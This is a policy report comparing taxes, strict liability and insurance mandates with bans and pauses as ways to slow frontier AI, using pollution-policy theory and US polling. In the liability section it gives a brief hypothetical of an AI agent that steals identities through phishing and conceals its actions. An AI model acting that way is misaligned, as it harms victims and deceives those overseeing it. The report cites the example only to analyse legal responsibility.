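# The political feasibility of AI taxes, liability and insurance mandates compared with bans and pauses

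## What is being compared, and what does it mean for one measure to be easier to enact?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, do this work using enormous amounts of computing power, or "compute". Some people want governments to slow these companies down. They may fear a catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI systems, or they may fear that jobs will vanish faster than workers can retrain.

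People who want to slow AI development disagree about method. Some would keep it legal but make it more expensive through taxes, liability for harm or compulsory insurance. Such measures are cost-raising brakes. Others would forbid part of the work outright, which is a prohibition. Cost-raising brakes are politically attractive because they look friendlier to markets than bans do, and so should be easier to pass. This advantage matters much only if they are in fact easier to pass and the ones that pass are strong enough to slow development.

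### Making AI dearer

A compute tax is a tax on the computing power, chips or data-center electricity that AI uses. Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax on data-center electricity in 2026, apparently the first of its kind in the United States, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). A company can respond to such a tax by using less of the taxed input, switching to something untaxed, or raising its prices and losing some customers. The tax slows frontier AI to the extent that the company trains less or earns less to spend on the next training run.

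As a rough illustration, a 100% tax on AI chips halves the number of chips that a fixed budget will buy. If better chips and algorithms double what a given budget can do each year, the tax causes a one-time delay of about a year, after which developers advance at the same pace as before. The delay is shorter if they respond by raising their budgets. The tax rate would have to keep rising to slow the pace of progress.

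A token tax applies to the units of text or data that a model processes, or to their sale value. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a version in which a provider that bills a customer $1 under a 10% tax owes the government 10 cents. It covers only final consumers' use, so a chatbot that one business sells to another is exempt. Because the tax applies to use and not to training, it would slow frontier AI only indirectly, by reducing the sales that pay for the next model. Irwin and colleagues regard this as a merit, and rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on computing operations.

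Strict liability is a duty to pay for the harm that one's product or activity causes, whether or not one was careless. The law already applies it to a few unusually dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil also helped design a Rhode Island bill that would extend strict liability to some harms caused by AI. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he explains the bill with the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals identities through phishing emails and hides what it is doing. At present, the victims would have to prove that the developer skipped a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if a human who did the same thing would be liable, and if neither the user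 nor any company that had modified the model intended the theft or could have foreseen it.

Liability slows development by putting a price on expected harm. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, its developer faces an expected bill of $10 million. A developer that can remove the danger for less than that should do so, and one that can't must weigh the $10 million against the profit from release. Ordinary negligence law does less to slow development. Gabriel Weil expects courts applying it to ask whether a company followed established safety practices, not whether it was reasonable to build the system at all. Even strict liability doesn't fully cover the worst disasters, which may bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue. Weil's solution, the subject of AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), is to let people sue over disasters that are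 "nearly catastrophic".

An insurance mandate is a legal duty to hold a minimum amount of insurance before developing or selling an AI system. For example, a statute might require $1 billion of cover before anyone releases a model above a certain size. The insurer then has a reason to estimate the risk, and the developer pays for that risk in advance through its premium. But the policy covers only what the developer legally owes, so a developer that isn't liable to its victims has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, therefore argue that insurance probably will not make companies pay for the harm they cause unless they are also liable for it. A mandate can also act as a ban if no insurer will sell the required policy.

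### Forbidding it

A ban forbids an activity permanently. An example would be a law against ever building a system more capable than people at nearly everything. A pause, or moratorium, forbids an activity temporarily. The essay *We're Not Ready* says it would probably be good for the US to forbid training runs larger than those behind the best current models until there is a convincing scientific way to bound the risks. A cap forbids only what exceeds a set size, such as training runs that use more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) says regulatory proposals often use this figure.

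In practice the categories overlap, and most proposed pauses are caps with an end date. The "Compute Pause Button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues design would halt training above a threshold, using chips built not to exceed a limit, registers of who owns which chips, and quotas on chip production. All prohibitions remove an option, which appeals to people who fear a catastrophe because a rich company can pay a tax and carry on. Faivre and Cen, who favor AI taxes, concede that firms may treat a tax as a fee and continue for as long as paying it is profitable.

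A government can also use both at once. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the total compute that a company may spend on research and development, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate cap on any single training run as a backstop. The caps are meant for dangers that could arrive suddenly, and the tax is meant for harms that grow more gradually.

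An early proposal to slow AI through taxation shows how thin the line between the families can be. It came out of a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, soon after the release of GPT-4. In its simplest form, the tax on training a model was

tax = γ × P × D, less an exempt amount,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the size of the training data in bytes, and γ is a rate that depends on the type of data. Multiplying P by D spares models that are small or that learn from little data. As an illustration, the proposers chose γ so that training ChatGPT, which they put at 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, would incur a tax of $1 billion. That was about 200 times their figure for the cost of the training run. At the same rate, a skin-cancer detector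 with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents.

A proposed tax of 200 times the cost of a training run was legally a charge, but it would have come close to prohibiting large models because few companies would have paid it. Its proposers hoped for wide support from artists angry about the use of their images and workers worried about their jobs, with the revenue going to social programs. One reader objected that a tax is better suited to carbon emissions, where millions of emitters each do a little harm. In frontier AI, perhaps five companies matter and the first to reach a new level creates most of the risk, so the reader thought it would be simpler to require those companies to ask permission. If that is right, the case for a tax rests largely on its revenue and political appeal.

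### The claim under test

Charges have several political advantages. They leave the choices to firms, so a legislature does not have to decide which models are too dangerous to build. Taxes raise money, and whoever would receive it has a reason to support them. Faivre and Cen also point out that companies already know how to file and pay taxes, and governments know how to collect and audit them. In the US Congress, major tax legislation can pass the Senate by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, without the supermajority often needed to overcome a filibuster.

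Weil also argues that liability does not require consensus about how large the risks are, because developers pay only if harm occurs. Rules that prescribe precautions in advance do require some consensus, and there is none. A legislator who thinks the dangers are imaginary could vote for strict liability and expect it to cost developers very little. To support a prohibition, the same legislator would have to give up something now because of a danger he or she does not believe in. So charges of all kinds should meet less resistance than prohibitions.

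These advantages don't apply equally to every tax, liability rule and insurance mandate, though. Liability rules and insurance mandates raise almost no revenue, so they would not ordinarily qualify for reconciliation. Existing administrative systems help an electricity tax, which can use meters already in place, much more than a tax on training runs, which requires someone to measure compute, as a cap does. Al Ramiah and colleagues in fact compare enforcing their pause to collecting taxes. Authorities would set rules, block violations up front, much as employers withhold payroll tax, and audit afterwards.

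The useful comparison is between measures of similar stringency, meaning how much a measure as enacted changes what AI developers do. A 1% levy on chips is surely easier to pass than a ban on training large models, but that may be only because it does much less. A tax heavy enough to stop large training runs would quite possibly meet the same opposition as a ban on them. If so, charges are easier to enact only because they are usually small.

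### Five steps to an effective law

"Easier to enact" can refer to success at several different stages. Someone has to propose the measure. It may then gain sponsors from both parties, which suggests it could outlast a change of government. A legislature has to pass it, and it has to escape a veto and survive challenges in court. A US state law also has to survive preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. (The ten-year federal "moratorium" that Weil opposed in 2025 was a preemption proposal that would have halted state regulation of AI, not AI itself.) Finally, the measure has to avoid dilution, a loss of stringency through amendments, exemptions, delays or offsetting subsidies.

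In this report, political feasibility means the chance that a measure is enacted and then survives with its main provisions intact. It is the chance of enactment multiplied by the chance that the enacted measure keeps those provisions. In a hypothetical example, a tax with a 30% chance of becoming law and a 10% chance of then keeping its main provisions has a 3% chance of doing both. A cap with a 5% chance of becoming law and a 60% chance of then keeping its main provisions is equally feasible, although the tax would seem six times as feasible if only enactment counted. Sponsorship from both parties is more a sign of feasibility than a requirement for it, because reconciliation lets a united majority act alone.

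The last step is a particular worry for taxes. Faivre and Cen warn that an AI tax may pass "only in a weakened form", because AI companies are rich and technically sophisticated while the people who would benefit from the revenue are many and scattered. Adjustable rates, thresholds and credits make a tax easy to negotiate, but they also give lobbyists more ways to weaken it.

### Slowing AI and other aims

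People can support the same tax for incompatible reasons. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* divides supporters of a compute tax into those who want to slow AI by making computing more expensive and those who want a new source of revenue for an economy that depends less on human labor. Gordon and Patel explain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that if a tax sharply reduces AI use, little is left to tax, while a tax that raises substantial revenue can probably do little to slow AI.

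Economists have come to AI taxes mainly out of concern about jobs. Dartmouth's *Study* (2022) summarizes research by economists at Dartmouth and MIT, which concluded that automation was happening too fast and should slow by half. One of them, Nathan Zorzi, wanted government to tax automation to slow its adoption while displaced workers retrained. In May 2026 the economist Anton Korinek told the *Wall Street Journal* that the compute tax had become much more mainstream in three months, as PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) reports. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate, called it "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation (quoted by the Cato Institute, 2026). Zorzi and Johnson want to slow the spread of automation through the economy, which a tax could do while hardly affecting the training of more capable models.

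Korinek himself advises against compute taxes for now. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood compare them to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Their reasoning draws on a standard result in public finance, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971: a government in search of revenue does better to tax what people finally consume than the inputs that firms use in production. A consumer's chatbot subscription is final consumption and compute is mostly an input, so they favor token taxes on consumers. Where Korinek and Lockwood's working paper (2026) does leave room for a compute tax, its guidance is to exempt AI development, which is the very activity that a brake on frontier AI has to reach. (Korinek sits, unpaid, on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

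Most American AI tax measures of 2026 aim to raise revenue, compensate workers, or protect households from rising electricity bills. Senator Ron Wyden, for example, presented his proposed excise tax on new data centers as a way to help the communities and workers most affected by construction. Such measures are weak evidence about the feasibility of taxes meant to slow AI. They appeal to voters who may not want to slow it, and their sponsors have good reason to choose rates that keep the taxed activity going. If one passes, it shows that a legislature is willing to raise money from data centers, but not that it would tax frontier training in order to reduce it.

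The record is still some evidence about resistance, because opponents often treat an AI tax as a brake whatever its sponsors intend. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from a technology-policy think tank, urges policymakers to help workers adjust instead of slowing AI with a compute tax. A revenue measure that passes despite such objections has faced part of the opposition that a real brake would face. The same caution applies to bans and pauses. A county that halts data-center construction because it is short of water has enacted a moratorium, but its vote is little evidence of whether Congress would ever pause the training of frontier models.

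## What does political economy predict about charges and prohibitions?

Most theory about how governments choose between charges and prohibitions comes from the study of pollution. Economists usually advise governments to tax pollution, or to issue a fixed number of permits that firms can trade. Either way, the firms that can cut emissions most cheaply do most of the cutting. American legislators have mostly done something else. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, looked back over thirty years of US practice and found far more direct limits than taxes or permits. When Congress did create permits, it nearly always gave them away to existing polluters. (The finished article appeared in 1998 as *The Choice of Regulatory Instruments in Environmental Policy*.)

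This history casts some doubt on the idea that charges are easier to enact, because caps, such as pollution limits, were the normal choice. One influential explanation is that polluters preferred caps.

### Who keeps the money

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed this explanation in a 1975 article, *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*. For example, suppose demand for a product is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold, and each unit costs 40 to make. Competition pushes the price down to 40, so firms sell 60 units and earn only a normal return.

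Now suppose the government wants to cut sales to 50 units. It could impose a tax of 10 per unit. The price rises to 50, buyers take 50 units, the state collects 500 and the firms still make no profit. Or it could set a quota of 50 units and divide it free among the existing firms. The price again rises to 50, but the firms owe no tax, so they keep the extra 10 on each unit, a total profit of 500.

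Buyers lose 550 under either the tax or the quota. They pay 500 more for what they still buy and lose 50 in benefit on the ten units they no longer buy. The 500 goes to the government under the tax and to firms under the quota, so firms prefer the quota. In this example, they even prefer it to no regulation. Oates and Portney (2001), in *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy*, compare the outcome to a cartel.

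The extra profit lasts only while newcomers stay out. As Keohane and colleagues point out, existing firms therefore have a reason to want rules that burden new entrants more, and US pollution standards have typically been much stricter for new plants than for old ones.

The same market gives these results for other levels of severity:

| Units sold | Tax needed | Price | Money raised (to the state under a tax, to firms under a free quota) |
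|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 900 |
| 10 | 50 | 90 | 500 |
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 0 |

Firms earn the most under a quota of 30, which is also the quantity a monopolist would choose to sell. A tighter quota earns them less. Real firms have fixed costs that make very small output expensive per unit, so their gains would end at a looser quota than the table suggests.

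A tax of 60 raises the price to 100, at which nobody buys, so the tax works as a ban. It raises no money, and a quota of zero leaves no profit for firms to share, so firms have no financial reason to prefer either the tax or the quota. Buchanan and Tullock's argument therefore applies to moderate limits but not to limits this severe, which people who fear a catastrophe from AI would often want.

### What the critics changed

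Yohe, in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, a comment that shares its title with the original article, objected that Buchanan and Tullock had compared a tax with a quota that was not its equivalent. Their quota handed the difference to the firms. Once the two match properly, the firms' preference disappears. In the example above, the state could auction the 50 units of quota. Firms would bid up to 10 for each, and the state would again have its 500. It could also tax sales and hand the revenue back to the firms in proportion to their past sales, and then they would have no reason to prefer a quota. (Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, another comment of the same name, disputed a separate part of the article, about consumers choosing between quotas and taxes on their own consumption.)

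So firms want to keep the 500, whatever the legal form. This makes the theory more useful for AI, where proposals take many forms. Fullerton (2001), in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, analyzed eight types of policy, including taxes, permits, regulations and legal liability. A government can design all eight to be equally efficient, but they still distribute gains and losses differently.

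Strict liability resembles a tax because even a careful developer has to pay for harm it causes, although the money goes to victims instead of the treasury. Negligence law resembles a safety standard because a careful developer owes nothing. A company that reasons like Buchanan and Tullock's polluters should therefore resist strict liability much as it resists a tax, and accept negligence law or a safety standard more readily.

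### How well the theory fits the evidence

There was little direct evidence about what firms lobby for when Keohane and colleagues reviewed the subject. Economists had mostly tested whether regulation raised firms' share prices. One study found that federal limits on cotton dust did, but a more comprehensive study of the same limits found the opposite.

The European carbon market later provided a better test. From 2005 the European Union capped carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry, and governments gave firms most of the permits they needed. In late April 2006 early reports of actual emissions leaked, and within three days the price of a permit fell from €28 to €14 a tonne. If the cap had only imposed costs on firms, shares in carbon-intensive firms should have risen when the permit price fell. Bushnell, Chong and Mansur (2013), in *Profiting from Regulation*, examined 552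 stocks and found that shares in these firms fell instead, particularly for firms that sold mainly within the EU. Investors apparently believed that expensive permits had raised these firms' prices by more than their costs. The number of permits a firm held relative to its emissions also affected how its share price responded.

This is good evidence that a cap with free permits can be profitable, but weaker evidence about why caps pass, since we can't tell from share prices who lobbied for what. The cap was also loose. Bushnell and colleagues note that by the end of its first phase, available permits exceeded measured emissions by about 2.8%.

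Oates and Portney doubt that polluters are the main force behind environmental law. Most such laws cost industry money and pass largely because the public is worried about damage. In one study they review, American regulators' decisions on whether to withdraw a pesticide ingredient depended largely on its health risks and its value to producers. Accounting for pressure from business and environmental groups explained the decisions considerably better. Industry probably influences the form of a measure more than whether a legislature acts. Public alarm about AI could therefore produce a prohibition that every company opposes.

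Companies also disagree with one another about regulation. The largest makers of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, supported banning them, in large part because they were best placed to sell substitutes. Large oil refineries supported a permit system for removing lead from gasoline, while small ones fought it, because the large ones could comply more cheaply. But legislators may overlook these differences. Keohane and colleagues cite a study in which members of Congress with a paper producer in their district voted against water-pollution controls whether or not the controls would have given that producer an advantage over its rivals.

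### Voters, activists and legislators

In the example, a tax and a quota raised the price equally, but voters can see a tax, while the cost of a quota is hidden in the price of the product. Keohane and colleagues therefore expect politicians to prefer quotas. Many people also dislike taxes as such. In a 2007 poll quoted in the economist Greg Mankiw's *Smart Taxes*, 73% of Americans thought it important to raise fuel-efficiency standards, while 5% supported a tax on driving.

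Prohibitions are also easier to explain, since a rule such as "no models above this size" is simpler than a formula for taxing computation. Legislators can claim credit for a strict rule and then weaken it with exemptions that few voters notice. Keohane and colleagues think that taxes and permits offer fewer convenient ways to do this. Europe's experience with pollution taxes is closer to Faivre and Cen's warning about weakened AI taxes. A survey cited by Oates and Portney found that nearly every European country that taxed pollution also granted significant exemptions, often to protect industries from foreign competition. Both charges and prohibitions therefore seem vulnerable to being weakened, though this may be easier to spot in a tax because its rate is public.

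Many environmental groups distrusted pollution taxes and permits, calling them "licenses to pollute". They also objected that tax rates are hard to raise once set, and that a tax moves the issue to congressional tax committees, which are generally more conservative than environment committees. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, instead backed tradable permits for sulfur dioxide in 1990, arguing that a cheaper method would make deeper cuts politically possible. Campaigners could make the same argument for an AI tax.

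Other forces favor charges, most obviously the support of whoever receives the revenue. That support has a limit. In the table, revenue peaks at a tax of 30, so a group that depends on the revenue would oppose an increase to 50 even if the increase restricted the product much more.

Ideology can also win support for charges. In a survey of congressional staff that Steven Kelman published in 1981, Republicans who liked pollution charges explained that "the free market works", usually without knowing the economic case for them. Democrats who opposed charges were about as ideological. This is the best support in the pollution literature for the view that a policy wins votes by looking market-friendly. But the Republicans were comparing charges with existing direct regulation. Where the alternative to an AI tax is no regulation, a conservative may well see the tax as more government.

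Liability avoids several of these difficulties. Courts and insurers already exist, so the legislature need not create an agency or announce a price. Developers pay later, through judgments and premiums, and consumers see only slightly higher prices. A liability rule might therefore meet less public hostility than a tax that cost developers the same amount on average.

Keohane and colleagues expected charges and permits to have better political prospects on new problems, where nobody has existing rules to defend. AI is such a problem. But their example was climate change, and Congress has passed no general carbon tax since, so novelty probably helps less than they expected.

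### How far this carries over to AI

The closest match to the quota in the example is a cap on computing with free allowances. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances for AI computing, mainly to save energy and help smaller developers. One standard way of handing out allowances that they describe is grandfathering, under which a company receives

A = γ × H,

where H is its past use and γ is a fraction below one. If γ is 0.9, a company that used 100 units receives 90 free, while a company that used one unit receives 0.9 and a newcomer receives nothing. Bornstein and Bedi already consider frontier AI an oligopoly, meaning a market with only a few sellers. Grandfathering would protect the companies in it, which might make a cap tolerable to them. It would also work against the authors' aim of helping smaller developers.

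Governments can cap production without leaving the profits from scarcity to companies if they auction the permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a plan by Larsen and colleagues under which countries would cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits and distribute the revenue to citizens. The paper treats this as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Companies that want to keep the profits from scarcity would probably oppose the plan about as strongly as they would oppose the tax.

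A pause on new training differs from both because it restricts investment in future products without restricting current sales. For example, a company that earned 100 a year from its existing models, spent 40 running them and spent 70 training their successors would lose 10 a year. If a pause stopped all training, the company would make a profit of 60 a year for as long as its customers stayed. Under a 100% tax on training, it would lose 80 a year if it trained as much as before.

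An AI company keeps training because its rivals would overtake it if it stopped, but a pause binds the rivals too. The savings on training could be substantial. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that training a leading model takes close to 10^27 operations, and that OpenAI uses very roughly that many in a year to answer its users. These estimates measure computing, not money, and exclude the experiments that precede a training run.

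The 1971 federal ban on television and radio advertising for cigarettes is a partial precedent for an AI pause. Six firms controlled over 99% of the American cigarette market in the 1970s, according to the magazine Regulation (1979). *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban* (1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes, but that it had stimulated competition before the ban. A ban on such spending could therefore benefit the whole industry, although economists disagree about whether this one raised profits. The firms moved much of their advertising to print, and AI developers under a pause might similarly put more effort into improving their existing models.

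AI companies may not welcome a pause on these grounds. Their investors have paid largely for future models, so losing the expected growth could easily outweigh saving a few years of training costs. A pause that forbids only training runs larger than today's largest would let weaker developers catch up, shrinking the leader's extra profits. Foreign developers outside the pause could also catch up with the leader or overtake it. Chipmakers would sell less under either a tax or a pause and get no share of the profits from scarcity, so they have reason to oppose both, and to oppose stricter versions more strongly.

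A permanent ban on all frontier AI would leave the companies no profits from it to share. The effect of banning only systems that nobody has built yet is less clear. Companies would lose no current sales, and legislators have often found it easier to burden unbuilt factories than working ones. But a company whose value depends on building such systems would still suffer a very large loss.

On liability, the theory suggests that companies would accept some rules in return for protection from lawsuits. *Regulation* said that warning labels legally protected cigarette makers from suits over damage to health. The protection proved incomplete, and in 1998 the industry reached a settlement with 46 states. Bornstein and Bedi mention a 2025 proposal by Dean Ball to protect AI companies from liability when people misuse their products, if the companies opt into private safety certification.

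Insurance mandates could win business support more easily. Insurers would gain customers, and a large developer could afford a modest policy that a small rival could not. A mandate to insure against a catastrophe would probably lose the support of both insurers and large developers, since insurers might refuse to sell the policy.

### Predictions to check against the record

If these arguments hold for AI, the record of 2025 and 2026 should show most of the following.

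1. Frontier developers fight taxes at least as hard as limits of similar stringency, unless the limits come without free allowances or other protection for existing firms. If they accept heavy taxes while fighting mild limits, Buchanan and Tullock's argument doesn't carry over.
2. Developers disagree with one another about limits on training, and those behind the leader are more willing to accept them. Uniform opposition would suggest that lost growth matters more to all of them than profits from scarcity.
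3. The charges that pass are small or full of exemptions. A tax heavy enough to stop large training runs does no better than a ban. If one passed where a comparable ban had failed, that would be strong evidence that charges really are easier to enact.
4. Taxes do best where the revenue has a definite recipient. Once a tax is in force, its recipients resist any increase that would shrink the taxed activity enough to reduce their income.
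5. Liability rules get further than taxes with the same expected cost, but developers try to replace strict liability with safety standards and protection from lawsuits.
6. The prohibitions that pass fall mainly on things not yet built, such as new data centers or future models, and leave existing products alone. A law that withdrew a popular AI model from sale would count against this.

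## Does the public prefer taxes, liability or bans?

The history of pollution policy suggests that voters would rather limit AI than tax it, because they notice the cost of a tax more easily than the cost of a limit. American polls on AI neither confirm nor refute this, because none of those discussed below had respondents choose between a tax, a liability rule and a ban that would slow AI by similar amounts.

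The polls do show that most Americans would accept slower AI progress. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

In a Gallup survey, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% put speed first (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the US to lead in AI, so the sponsor probably wasn't looking for this result. However, Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

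### Support for a ban depends on the question

Since late 2025, support for forbidding some form of AI has ranged from 18% to 82%. Much of the evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the results of an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026. The institute, a think tank concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, made respondents choose between two approaches at a time. "No regulation" left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. "Regulatory guardrails" required developers to build in protections against extreme risks. The "ban" was really a pause, making it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones until research showed that they would be safe.

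The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023. For its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a polling firm interviewed 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and judged reasons for and against developing them. They also rated several approaches to development one by one, including an immediate pause.

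Three other polls asked about different prohibitions:

- Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, as Common Dreams reported in September 2026.
- For Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), the survey company gave 1,000 adults a list of seven policies on June 3–8 and let them tick as many as they liked. It sponsored the poll itself.
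- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,397 adults whom interviewers phoned in March.

| What respondents could favor stopping | How the poll asked | In favor | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than humans, until companies show they can control it | Agree or disagree | 82% | AI Policy Institute |
| Superintelligent AI for good, and advanced AI for now | Support or oppose one bill | 68% | Data for Progress |
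| Advanced AI, until there is proof of safety | Rate each approach separately | 64% | Future of Life Institute |
| Models more powerful than today's, for now | Choose this or no regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
| New data centers in the respondent's community | Choose this or data centers with no AI rules | 57% | AI Policy Institute |
| New data centers in the respondent's community | Choose this or data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | AI Policy Institute |
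| AI-generated images or audio in political ads | Choose a ban, disclosure or no rules | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Models more powerful than today's, for now | Choose this or guardrails | 21% | AI Policy Institute |
| All use of AI | Tick any of seven policies | 18% | Verasight |

The least popular ban would take away something people already have. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February and March 2026 survey of 1,330 adult citizens, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 67% said they had used AI at least a few times in the past month. The bans that won majorities cover models and data centers that nobody has built yet, which is where the theory of instrument choice predicts prohibitions will apply.

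The alternative respondents are offered matters at least as much. The same pause on stronger models had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was guardrails. So at least two-thirds of the people who chose the pause in the first question did not choose it in the second. They seem to have wanted some restraint on AI companies, and the pause was the only one the first question offered. Support for the local data-center ban fell from 57% to 38% for the same reason.

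The wording also favored the guardrails option, which it described as protecting against bioweapons and against AI evading human control, with no mention of drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), describes the central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of these three choices contains no counterarguments. Some respondents might have chosen the pause if the question had raised doubts about whether anyone knows how to build such guardrails.

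The 82% at the top of the table agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Taken literally, this is close to the pause that only 21% preferred to guardrails. But people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and someone can think companies should wait without wanting a law that makes them wait.

Respondents who rate policies one at a time can support measures that conflict. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% supported an immediate pause and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, according to the institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Those figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both. Many of them may have meant only that they want more caution.

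The bill in the Data for Progress poll would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had established safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Some of the 68% who supported it may have cared mostly about getting the rules. But 63% of Republicans supported it, which is hard to explain as partisan loyalty because the proposal came from two of the most left-wing members of Congress.

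Offering a neutral option in a poll can also make the public look less hostile than it is. Quinnipiac found 65% against an AI data center in their community and 24% for it. Annenberg, which let people say they neither supported nor opposed new data centers in their area, found 49% against, 21% for and 30% neutral. Among those who took a side, opposition was similar, at 73% in the Quinnipiac poll and 70% in the Annenberg poll.

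Sponsors influence the interpretation of polls as well as the questions. The AI Policy Institute concluded that most voters want safe deployment rather than an outright ban. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against the big technology companies, concluded from dozens of polls in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that voters back "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". Both groups can cite real majorities. The safest reading is that most Americans would accept a pause on stronger models, and perhaps a fifth would choose it first.

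### What people think of taxes and liability

The most popular item on Verasight's list was a tax on AI companies and data centers, with the revenue paid to all Americans as a dividend. It had 39.9% support, more than twice as much as banning AI. But a tax of unknown size is much milder than a ban on all use of AI, so this result does not show that taxes are more popular than bans in general.

The 39.9% doesn't show that a majority was opposed either, because people usually mark a few favorites on a tick-all-that-apply list and skip other policies they would accept if asked. The dividend presumably helped, as promises about how revenue will be used often do. But it can't be the whole explanation, since 35.9% chose removing tax breaks for data centers, which offered respondents no payment.

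Americans support much heavier demands on AI companies in other polls. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% favored making the companies give half their stock to a public wealth fund. Few charges could be less market-friendly, so this one should have polled badly if voters preferred charges because they respect markets.

Retraining and other workforce policies had significantly more support than taxes in CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). The survey covered 79 economic policies, some of them specific to AI. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy and then had to support or oppose it. Sixty-one of the policies had more supporters than opponents. CSAIP, which develops economic policies for an economy shaped by AI, also found strong support for measures that make AI companies responsible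 for the disruption they cause.

All these questions present taxes as a way to raise money or share wealth. They don't mention that a tax might slow AI, so respondents who chose the dividend may have assumed the industry would keep growing.

Liability has majority support, about as much as a pause does. The advocacy group Demand Progress commissioned an online poll that ran September 6–11, 2025 (*Instead of Listening to Americans*). In it, 59% of adults and 62% of registered voters said that people harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" from AI should be able to hold developers or deployers liable (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). In an older poll, 73% supported making companies liable for harm (AI Policy Institute, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*).

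Neither result shows whether people want even careful companies to pay for harm, as strict liability requires. Demand Progress asked about "faulty" recommendations, and most people would expect a company to pay for a faulty product. The question also brings to mind a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, not a disaster that could bankrupt the developer. The AI Policy Institute's "no regulation" option comes closer to testing who people think should bear responsibility, since it put all of it on users, and only 8% chose it over guardrails. But that option also meant no new rules for developers, so we can't tell which part people disliked. None of the polls covered compulsory insurance.

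A better test would ask each respondent about one randomly chosen measure: a pause, a compute tax, strict liability or an insurance mandate. All respondents would read that their measure would delay more powerful models by about a year, along with the same arguments about jobs, safety and China. Differences in support would then reflect the type of measure rather than its severity.

### Evidence from carbon taxes

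Researchers have compared policy types more carefully for climate change than for AI. Rhodes, Axsen and Jaccard surveyed 1,306 Canadians about voluntary programs, regulations and carbon pricing for *Exploring Citizen Support for Different Types of Climate Policy* (2017). Regulations and voluntary programs had the most support, and a carbon tax, which economists usually favor, had the most opposition.

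Returning the money may not be enough to win public support for a tax. *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (Douenne and Fabre, 2022) reports a survey of about 3,000 people in France in early 2019, soon after mass protests had forced the government to abandon a fuel tax increase. The survey described a higher carbon tax that would return its revenue to adults in equal payments of about €110 a year. About 70% of respondents rejected it and 10% accepted it.

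Most French households would have gained money from the tax, because richer people buy more fuel and everyone would get the same payment. Only 14% of respondents expected to gain. Many also doubted that the tax would reduce pollution. Douenne and Fabre estimated that people who changed their minds on these points would become much more likely to support the tax, but giving respondents accurate information changed few minds. In the same survey, a majority favored stricter environmental standards.

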